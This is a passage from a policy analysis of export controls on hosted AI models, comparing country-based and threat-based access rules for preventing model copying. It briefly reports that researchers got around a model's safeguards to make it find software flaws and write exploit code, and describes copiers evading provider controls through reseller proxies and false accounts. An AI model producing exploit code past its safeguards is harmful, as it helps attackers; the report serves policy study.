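Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

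The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

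Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, Chinese military intelligence could have used Kimi to do most of what Amazon had demonstrated, so the order kept little from them. Nationality was also a poor match for the reported problem, because the order did not restrict American users, and an American criminal could have used Amazon's method just as well as a foreign one.

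Lutnick did not give copying as a reason for the order, although the White House later alleged that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The order is therefore better evidence of how a nationality rule works in practice than of how well it prevents copying.

### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company disabled both models for all customers by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

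Anthropic could not have solved the problem by blocking foreign network addresses, because that would have stopped an American travelling in France but not a French citizen living in Texas. It could ask for identity documents, but it had not collected them from most customers. Even a passport would not always show whether someone was allowed to use the model, because under the export regulations a US permanent resident is not a "foreign person". A German with US permanent residence could use the model, while a German colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

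Business customers would have had to check their own staff too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of their AI users, and to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models, including sales platforms and code-management systems.

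Export controls were designed for goods that are shipped. A manufacturer knows where it ships a machine, and an inspector can visit the buyer and check the serial number, but a provider ships nothing when someone queries a hosted model. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials and companies no longer agree on what counts as an export.

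### Allied customers and foreign staff

The order treated a Canadian programmer the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

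More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the order in a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

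Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. It also said American officials thought some partners with access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, had links to China that were too close. This concern is broader than any of the four tests, since a South Korean company can pass all of them and still have a Chinese supplier or business partner that worries officials.

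### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the controls. On June 30, 18 days after the controls began, the government lifted them for both models. The table shows who had access at each stage.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
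| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, including foreign staff |
| July 1 | The public, with cloud platforms to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks on wider access |

The June 26 exemption depended on the institution rather than each employee's nationality, which made it much easier to apply because Anthropic could restore an approved customer's access without checking its employees' passports. But Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting when Fable returned, so Mythos customers in allied countries were without access for longer than those on the approved American list.

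The return of Fable did not depend on a nationality check either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the method Amazon reported. The classifier also wrongly flagged honest customers' ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

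Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* says Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A provider would therefore be wise to prepare for another order. It could keep a list of verified organisations that it can reconnect quickly, and customers could arrange in advance to switch to another model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

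The Biden administration had tried a more detailed system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to control where companies could build large AI data centres. Eighteen close allies, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-total ban.

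The rule also introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except those whose weights anyone could download. Officials considered where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered as well as the export's destination, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Canada.

The Diffusion Rule and the June order would have treated the same customers differently. Legion's Canadian developers worked in a country in the rule's top tier, yet the order put them in the same category as users in China. The Diffusion Rule controlled transfers of weights, not ordinary use of a hosted model, so a copier who needed only answers could have kept querying Claude or GPT without breaking the rule.

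In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, so nobody found out how well the tiers would have worked. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. Mayer Brown describes the policy since then as one of not enforcing the rule.

### China's limits on its own models

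In July 2026, Reuters reported that China was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce had reportedly discussed the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the talks covered both closed and open models. Officials also considered making theft or leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. They had not decided whether to impose restrictions or how broad they would be.

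On October 16, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, chip designs and computing clusters. The proposal was narrower than the July talks had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs. The controls would cover transferring weights and source code, and running a restricted model on computers abroad.

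The proposed limits include a size of at least two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size limit. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as in the Diffusion Rule. The two sources differ on the role of "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Straits Times describes a model as restricted if it was trained on such data and also exceeds a limit, while Shivam treats the data and the limits as separate grounds for restriction.

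China's Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. Foreign companies could therefore keep using weights they had already downloaded, but could not be sure of getting the next model on the same terms.

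The system's registration requirement took effect immediately, before the consultation ended on November 15. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list and thinks officials wanted better data before deciding what to license.

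By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to Chinese state television said AI companies could continue their commercial work as usual. The early effect was therefore to add paperwork for exporters without cutting foreign access.

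### Enforcement and side effects

Anthropic's ownership rule did not stop the companies it was meant to exclude. The Alibaba campaign of May to July 2026 came about eight months after Anthropic announced the rule. Copiers used reseller proxies and false accounts, so Anthropic often could not check who really owned an account when it was opened. The rule may still have stopped subsidiaries that applied under their own names, but Anthropic has not published how many companies it refused or how many refusals it later reversed.

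An ownership rule is more useful after an investigation. Anthropic still has to trace a group of accounts to an excluded company, but it can then close them without proving that the company trained a model on the answers, which makes enforcement faster.

The June order did the most visible harm, because Anthropic had to cut off permitted users along with prohibited ones. The 18-day shutdown also prevented copying of Fable 5 more thoroughly than any identity check could have, since even a convincing false account could not reach the model. But copiers could still query Anthropic's other models, including Opus.

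## Choosing between country-based and threat-based rules

Under a country-based rule, a provider grants or refuses access based on a customer's location, nationality, place of incorporation or ownership. Under a threat-based rule, the provider considers what the customer does or could do with the model, whatever the customer's country. A provider with a country-based rule might refuse a Chinese-owned shipping company that only wants to translate customs forms, yet accept an American company that is secretly training a rival model. With a threat-based rule, the provider would try to accept the shipping company and refuse the company training the rival model.

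Much of the disagreement arises because people worry about different harms. If companies in Shanghai and California copy the same model, the provider may lose as much business to one as to the other. A US official who worries about the Chinese military cares mainly about the copy in Shanghai.

### The case for country-based rules

Anthropic based its ownership rule mainly on the Chinese state's power to compel companies, even abroad. CNAS points to China's National Intelligence Law and National Cybersecurity Law, both from 2017, which require organisations to cooperate with the security services. A software company in Shanghai may want Claude only for bookkeeping, but officials could later demand its login. The provider therefore has to consider what the state could make a customer do, and the customer's past queries can't show this.

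Officials may not even need to approach the customer. According to CNAS, a congressional committee found that large reseller proxies send their traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, which have the same duty to cooperate. Just Security reports that the People's Liberation Army has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If commercial AI reaches the army this easily, a Chinese company's civilian purpose offers little reassurance.

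Supporters also want to protect the controls on advanced chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. A company with few chips can benefit from a rival's by having Claude write exercises or grade a student model's attempts. That work runs on American processors, so the company can save its own for training. Anthropic argues that copying at scale still takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit copying as well as ordinary training. IAPS treats measures against copying as one layer of a defence that includes chip controls.

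Intent is also hard to observe. IAPS distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. A provider can only infer that intent from traffic, often after the customer has collected thousands of answers, but it can look up an honest company's owners before the first query.

A country-based rule with a clear threshold is easy to apply. With Anthropic's 50% ownership threshold, an employee who has an accurate list of shareholders can decide most cases in minutes, and an applicant can predict the decision. A threat-based rule needs detectors, reviewers and an appeals process. However, the ownership rule also loses sales. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

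### How CNAS defines adversarial distillation

CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting capabilities at scale through unauthorised access to US systems in order to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up could use the same false accounts, prompts and training method as MiniMax without meeting this definition.

CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation covers only copying by foreign adversaries. If a provider discovered ten copying campaigns, six by Chinese companies and four by American ones, Chinese companies would be responsible for 60% of the campaigns. Under the definition, only those six would count, so foreign adversaries would be responsible for 100% of adversarial distillation. The 100% figure follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that country predicts copying.

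CNAS explains in a footnote that it included the adversary in its definition to focus on national security, and that other definitions are broader. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) refers to "malicious actors" and does not mention their country. The Theft Act defines the conduct and the actor separately, which makes it possible to ask how much copying comes from each country.

The narrow definition makes sense for the sanctions that CNAS proposes, because it keeps legitimate researchers and domestic disputes out of a national security programme. It is less suitable for a provider's own controls, because a provider needs to know when someone is copying its model even if the copier is in the United States.

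### The case for threat-based rules

Copiers already hide their country, and CNAS's own research shows how thoroughly. CNAS sorts the evidence about a customer into four kinds: who is asking, where the request comes from, how the account behaves over time, and what the prompts contain. A reseller proxy can replace the customer's identity, reroute the connection, and mix the customer's requests with other people's, but it can't hide the prompts, because the model needs them to produce an answer.

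Most evidence of a user's country comes from identity and network details, which a proxy can replace. A threat-based rule can also use the prompts, which reach the model even through a proxy. This is a strong argument for threat-based rules, though a copier who sends ordinary-looking questions can still avoid detection.

Even customers who use their real names can be hard to classify by country. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying the services. Google allowed such use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban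 distillation. OpenAI served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it said it could enforce its protections. In June 2026, it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

People outside China also copy and misuse models. Sokhansanj reports that Musk admitted at trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models so that customers could make sexual images of people without their consent. CNAS notes that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A rule against Chinese customers would not have excluded the defendant in the United Kingdom.

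Sokhansanj therefore wants policy to target false identities, misused credentials and attempts to return after a ban. An earlier article in Just Security, about software exports in general, proposes limiting the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers and leaving less dangerous ones widely available. A provider can combine the two approaches by basing access on both the customer's conduct and the model's capabilities.

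Opponents also warn that country-based rules alienate allies. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the June 2026 order showed foreign governments and companies that they could suddenly lose access to American AI. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. The R Street Institute expects such orders to push other countries towards developing their own models.

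Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing or the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. The order also covered every foreigner. A rule that excludes only companies under Chinese control would not affect a Japanese bank's access, so it should cause much less resentment in Tokyo.

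### Testing the comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares AI controls with attempts to control commercial spyware, which lets a government secretly read a target's phone. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely.

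The Council's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that sellers set up subsidiaries across borders to avoid any one country's restrictions. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Cross-border investment also made the real owners hard to trace. The Council concludes that controls that name specific companies and countries will fall behind a market that can keep creating new companies.

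The comparison works well for ownership. Chinese technology companies have used subsidiaries in Singapore much as QuaDream used one to reach Europe.

The comparison with spyware companies works less well for the relationship between buyer and seller. A spyware company wants the sale and moves to escape a government that would stop it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep copiers out, and the copiers change their names and addresses. The developers also host their most capable models, so they can cut off a customer at any time. Reseller proxies are more like spyware companies, because they profit from forbidden sales and can reopen under another name. The comparison is most useful for deciding how to deal with these resellers.

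The spyware record also can't show how many sales the controls prevented. Researchers can find a company that moved abroad, but they will rarely hear about a customer that gave up on buying or a company that was never founded. The rules may therefore still work better than no rules, despite frequent evasion.

The Council's proposals are less opposed to country-based rules than its paper's title suggests. The Council says it does not want to abandon export controls on frontier AI. It wants resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and officials to track directors and owners who move from a restricted company to a new one. It also wants the government to screen American investment in offensive AI abroad and to bring allies into the effort. Most of these measures would make ownership controls harder to evade. The spyware comparison therefore supports improving ownership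 checks more than replacing them with a purely threat-based rule.

### Replies from each side

Supporters of country-based rules can answer that the rules make copying harder even when laboratories evade them. Without such a rule, a Chinese laboratory could open one corporate account under its own name, negotiate a discount and get a high quota. With the rule, it has to pay a proxy, replace accounts and risk the provider shutting them down during a training run. Supporters can add that domestic copying needs no such rule, because a provider has a realistic chance of winning damages from an American start-up.

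Opponents can reply that Chinese law reaches every answer a Chinese company holds, including answers it bought through a proxy. If the largest copiers get in anyway, a country-based rule mainly removes customers who were honest about their owners. A provider can't observe intent directly, but it can observe acts such as giving a false company name, using a stolen credential or returning after a ban, and Sokhansanj's approach relies on acts of this kind.

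The Chinese state's power over its companies could also help to reduce copying. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. If Beijing told them to stop copying, they would find it hard to refuse. A penalty for copying gives companies a reason to stop that a ban on all Chinese companies does not, because stopping would not lift the ban. Just Security's plan for sanctions likewise ties each step to documented conduct.

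The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that Z.AI had planned to release in November. The article doesn't say which safeguards caused the delay. If they worked by examining traffic, the delay supports threat-based rules, but they could also include bans on accounts under Chinese control, which would support country-based rules.

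The same article reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This suggests that country-based rules can be more effective for hardware, since a large data centre is harder to hide than an account, but it provides little evidence of how well they work for access to a model.

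### What a customer's country adds to the evidence

A provider doesn't have to choose between ignoring country and treating it as decisive. It can weigh country in the same way as the warning signs in query traffic, using Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the provider considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the share of copiers who show a feature divided by the share of honest customers who do. A ratio of 1 means the feature doesn't help the provider distinguish copiers from honest customers.

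The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 100,000 business customers, and 100 of them are copiers, so the prior odds that a customer is a copier are 1 to 999. Sixty of the copiers are under Chinese control and the other 40 are American or European. Of the 99,900 honest customers, 2%, or 1,998, are under Chinese control.

First assume that the provider knows who controls every customer. The likelihood ratio for Chinese control is

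0.60 / 0.02 = 30

and the posterior odds are

(1 / 999) × 30 = 30 / 999

which is a probability of 2.9%. Chinese control makes a customer about 30 times as suspicious as before, but 97% of the customers under Chinese control are still honest. If the provider banned them all, it would lose 1,998 honest customers, stop 60 copiers and leave 40.

Country becomes much more useful alongside other evidence. Assume that a traffic detector flags 80% of copiers and 1% of honest customers, whatever their country. Its likelihood ratio is 80. For a flagged customer under Chinese control,

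(1 / 999) × 30 × 80 = 2,400 / 999

which is a probability of 71%. The flag without any information about country would give 7.4%.

Now assume that 57 of the 60 Chinese copiers hide behind proxies or false companies, while honest customers still tell the truth. Only three of the 100 copiers appear to be under Chinese control, so the likelihood ratio falls to

0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5

The table shows the probability that a customer is a copier in each situation.

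| What the provider sees | Country known | Country mostly concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese control, before checking traffic | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Traffic flag, before checking country | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Traffic flag and Chinese control | 71% | 11% |
| Traffic flag and no sign of Chinese control | 3.2% | 7.3% |

If copiers concealed their ownership, a ban on customers who appear to be under Chinese control would still remove 1,998 honest companies, but only three copiers. If one copier in 100 appeared Chinese, the ratio would be 0.5, and a customer who declared a Chinese owner would be less likely than the average customer to be a copier.

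Once a provider bans Chinese companies, copiers have a reason to hide their ownership, so figures from before the ban will overstate how well country identifies copiers afterwards. Signs of concealment can then be better evidence than country. If half of all copiers and 5% of honest customers give a location that conflicts with their payment or network details, such conflicts are 10 times as common among copiers. But honest customers may show them because they are travelling or use proxies for other reasons, so the provider would need to measure how often this happens.

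Nobody has published the real figures for this calculation. Nearly all the public accusations name Chinese companies, but American developers and agencies have concentrated on Chinese copying, and xAI's copying became public only because Musk had to testify. If the provider in the example adopted CNAS's definition, the likelihood ratio for Chinese control would rise from 30 to 50 because the 40 American and European copiers would no longer count, even if customers behaved as before.

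The 71% would also be too high if honest Chinese-owned companies triggered the detector more often than others, perhaps because they mix languages or have many engineers.

### Five applicants

The next table applies both kinds of rule to five imaginary applicants. The country-based rule resembles Anthropic's and excludes anyone who is in China or under Chinese control. The threat-based rule excludes anyone who copies the model or is likely to misuse it. The provider tries to identify them from their verified business, conduct and queries.

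| Applicant | Country-based rule | Threat-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory behind a reseller | Forbids access, but the provider sees only the reseller | Allows access until the provider links the accounts or recognises the prompts |
| A Chinese doctoral student in Europe | Allows access, unless the rule also covers nationality | Allows access with ordinary limits |
| A US start-up training a rival model | Allows access | Forbids this use, if the provider discovers it |
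| A bank in London with a Chinese parent | Forbids access | Allows banking work, with logs and a volume limit |
| A criminal group in an allied state | Allows access | Blocks dangerous requests that the safeguards recognise |

A country-based rule is meant above all to exclude the laboratory, yet the laboratory gets access through the reseller. A threat-based rule has the same problem at sign-up, but it gives the provider a better chance of detecting the laboratory later, because the provider can examine the prompts without knowing who sent them. If the laboratory's traffic is only a small part of the reseller's, both rules may fail unless the reseller has to check its own customers.

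A nationality test would exclude a student for holding a Chinese passport. Anthropic's argument about state compulsion concerns companies, and extending it to a student would require showing that the state could get something valuable through that person. If the student wanted to train a small research model on the answers, the provider could approve a fixed number of them, which would serve research better than either a ban or unlimited access.

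The biggest gap in a country-based rule is that it admits the start-up, which can pass every test of location and ownership with genuine documents and then copy the model as effectively as a Chinese laboratory could. The provider can ask the start-up about its business, check whether its traffic matches the answer, and sue if it breaks the contract.

The bank is the hardest case. Its daily work may be harmless, and a threat-based rule would let it summarise loan files. But its parent could be ordered to obtain the bank's access, and the provider might see nothing unusual until that happened. The provider can reduce the possible damage by capping query volume, keeping logs and withholding advanced hacking skills. If the bank's privacy requirements prevent the provider from keeping logs, refusing access is easier to justify.

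The criminal group may want help breaking into computers rather than a copy of the model, in which case a detector built to spot queries that collect training data may miss it. The provider needs safeguards against misuse that apply to everyone, including Americans. A country-based rule doesn't help here, and trusting customers from allied states more readily could make the group's work easier.

These are mostly difficult cases, and they don't show how common each kind of applicant is. A Chinese laboratory that applied under its own name would be an easy case, because it would be excluded by either a country-based rule or a threat-based rule that refuses developers of competing models.

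### Mixed designs

A provider can combine the approaches by listing particular companies after evidence has connected them with copying. It then refuses those companies and their subsidiaries but can still serve an unrelated Chinese-owned bank. The Entity List proposals from IAPS and Just Security would do this nationally, though only for foreign companies. A provider's own list could also include domestic copiers.

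A list needs a rule for subsidiaries, because a listed company could otherwise open a new one. The US Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China, according to Just Security. For resellers, which could have no shared owner on paper, CNAS suggests a wider search in which providers look more closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, infrastructure, payment channels or routing patterns with a listed one. A single match should prompt questions rather than an automatic ban, because unrelated companies can use the same hosting service.

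A second design uses country as one risk factor. In the invented example, the provider might ask a customer for more information when the probability of copying reaches 5%, and suspend service pending review at 50%. If the provider knows every customer's country, Chinese control alone gives a probability of 2.9%, so 1,998 honest companies would not lose access because of their country alone. Chinese control combined with a traffic flag gives 71%, which is high enough for suspension. The provider would suspend 68 customers, including 48 copiers and 20 honest companies that would need a quick way to appeal.

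This design would overlook 32 American and European copiers that the detector had correctly flagged, because a flagged customer with no Chinese connection has only a 3.2% probability of being a copier, which is below the level at which the provider asks questions. The provider can avoid this by investigating every traffic flag to some extent and using country only to decide which cases to examine first. It should also update the weight it gives to country as copiers change their behaviour.

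A third design reserves strict checks for the most dangerous capabilities. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, accepts restrictions on capabilities with clear military uses and on adversarial governments, but warns against limiting access for everyone else. He argues that legitimate foreign customers would turn to competitors and might stay with them after the restrictions ended.

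Strict checks are also more affordable for a small group. Anthropic announced an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. If investigating an organisation's ownership and control cost $2,000, checking all 150 would cost $300,000, while checking 100,000 business customers, many of whom only want help with emails or spreadsheets, would cost $200 million. With a small group, staff could also look at suppliers, contractors and the people who would hold the logins.

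Restricting dangerous capabilities does little to protect coding and the other general skills that copiers mainly want. To protect those skills, the provider still needs to verify resellers, link related accounts and examine traffic, whatever the customer's country. It could use a customer's ownership as supporting evidence in these checks and make ownership a condition of access only for the restricted tier.

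If a government decides which foreign customers can enter that tier, allies will want to know the terms in advance. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes an agreement that would state how Washington sets each partner's level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects the partner from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with greater access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit how access is passed to others. The last two duties could also help prevent copying, because they would require allied resellers to identify their customers. The agreement would also need to let a hospital or power company keep a basic service during a dispute, since an ally that could suddenly lose all access would have good reason to build its systems on another country's model.
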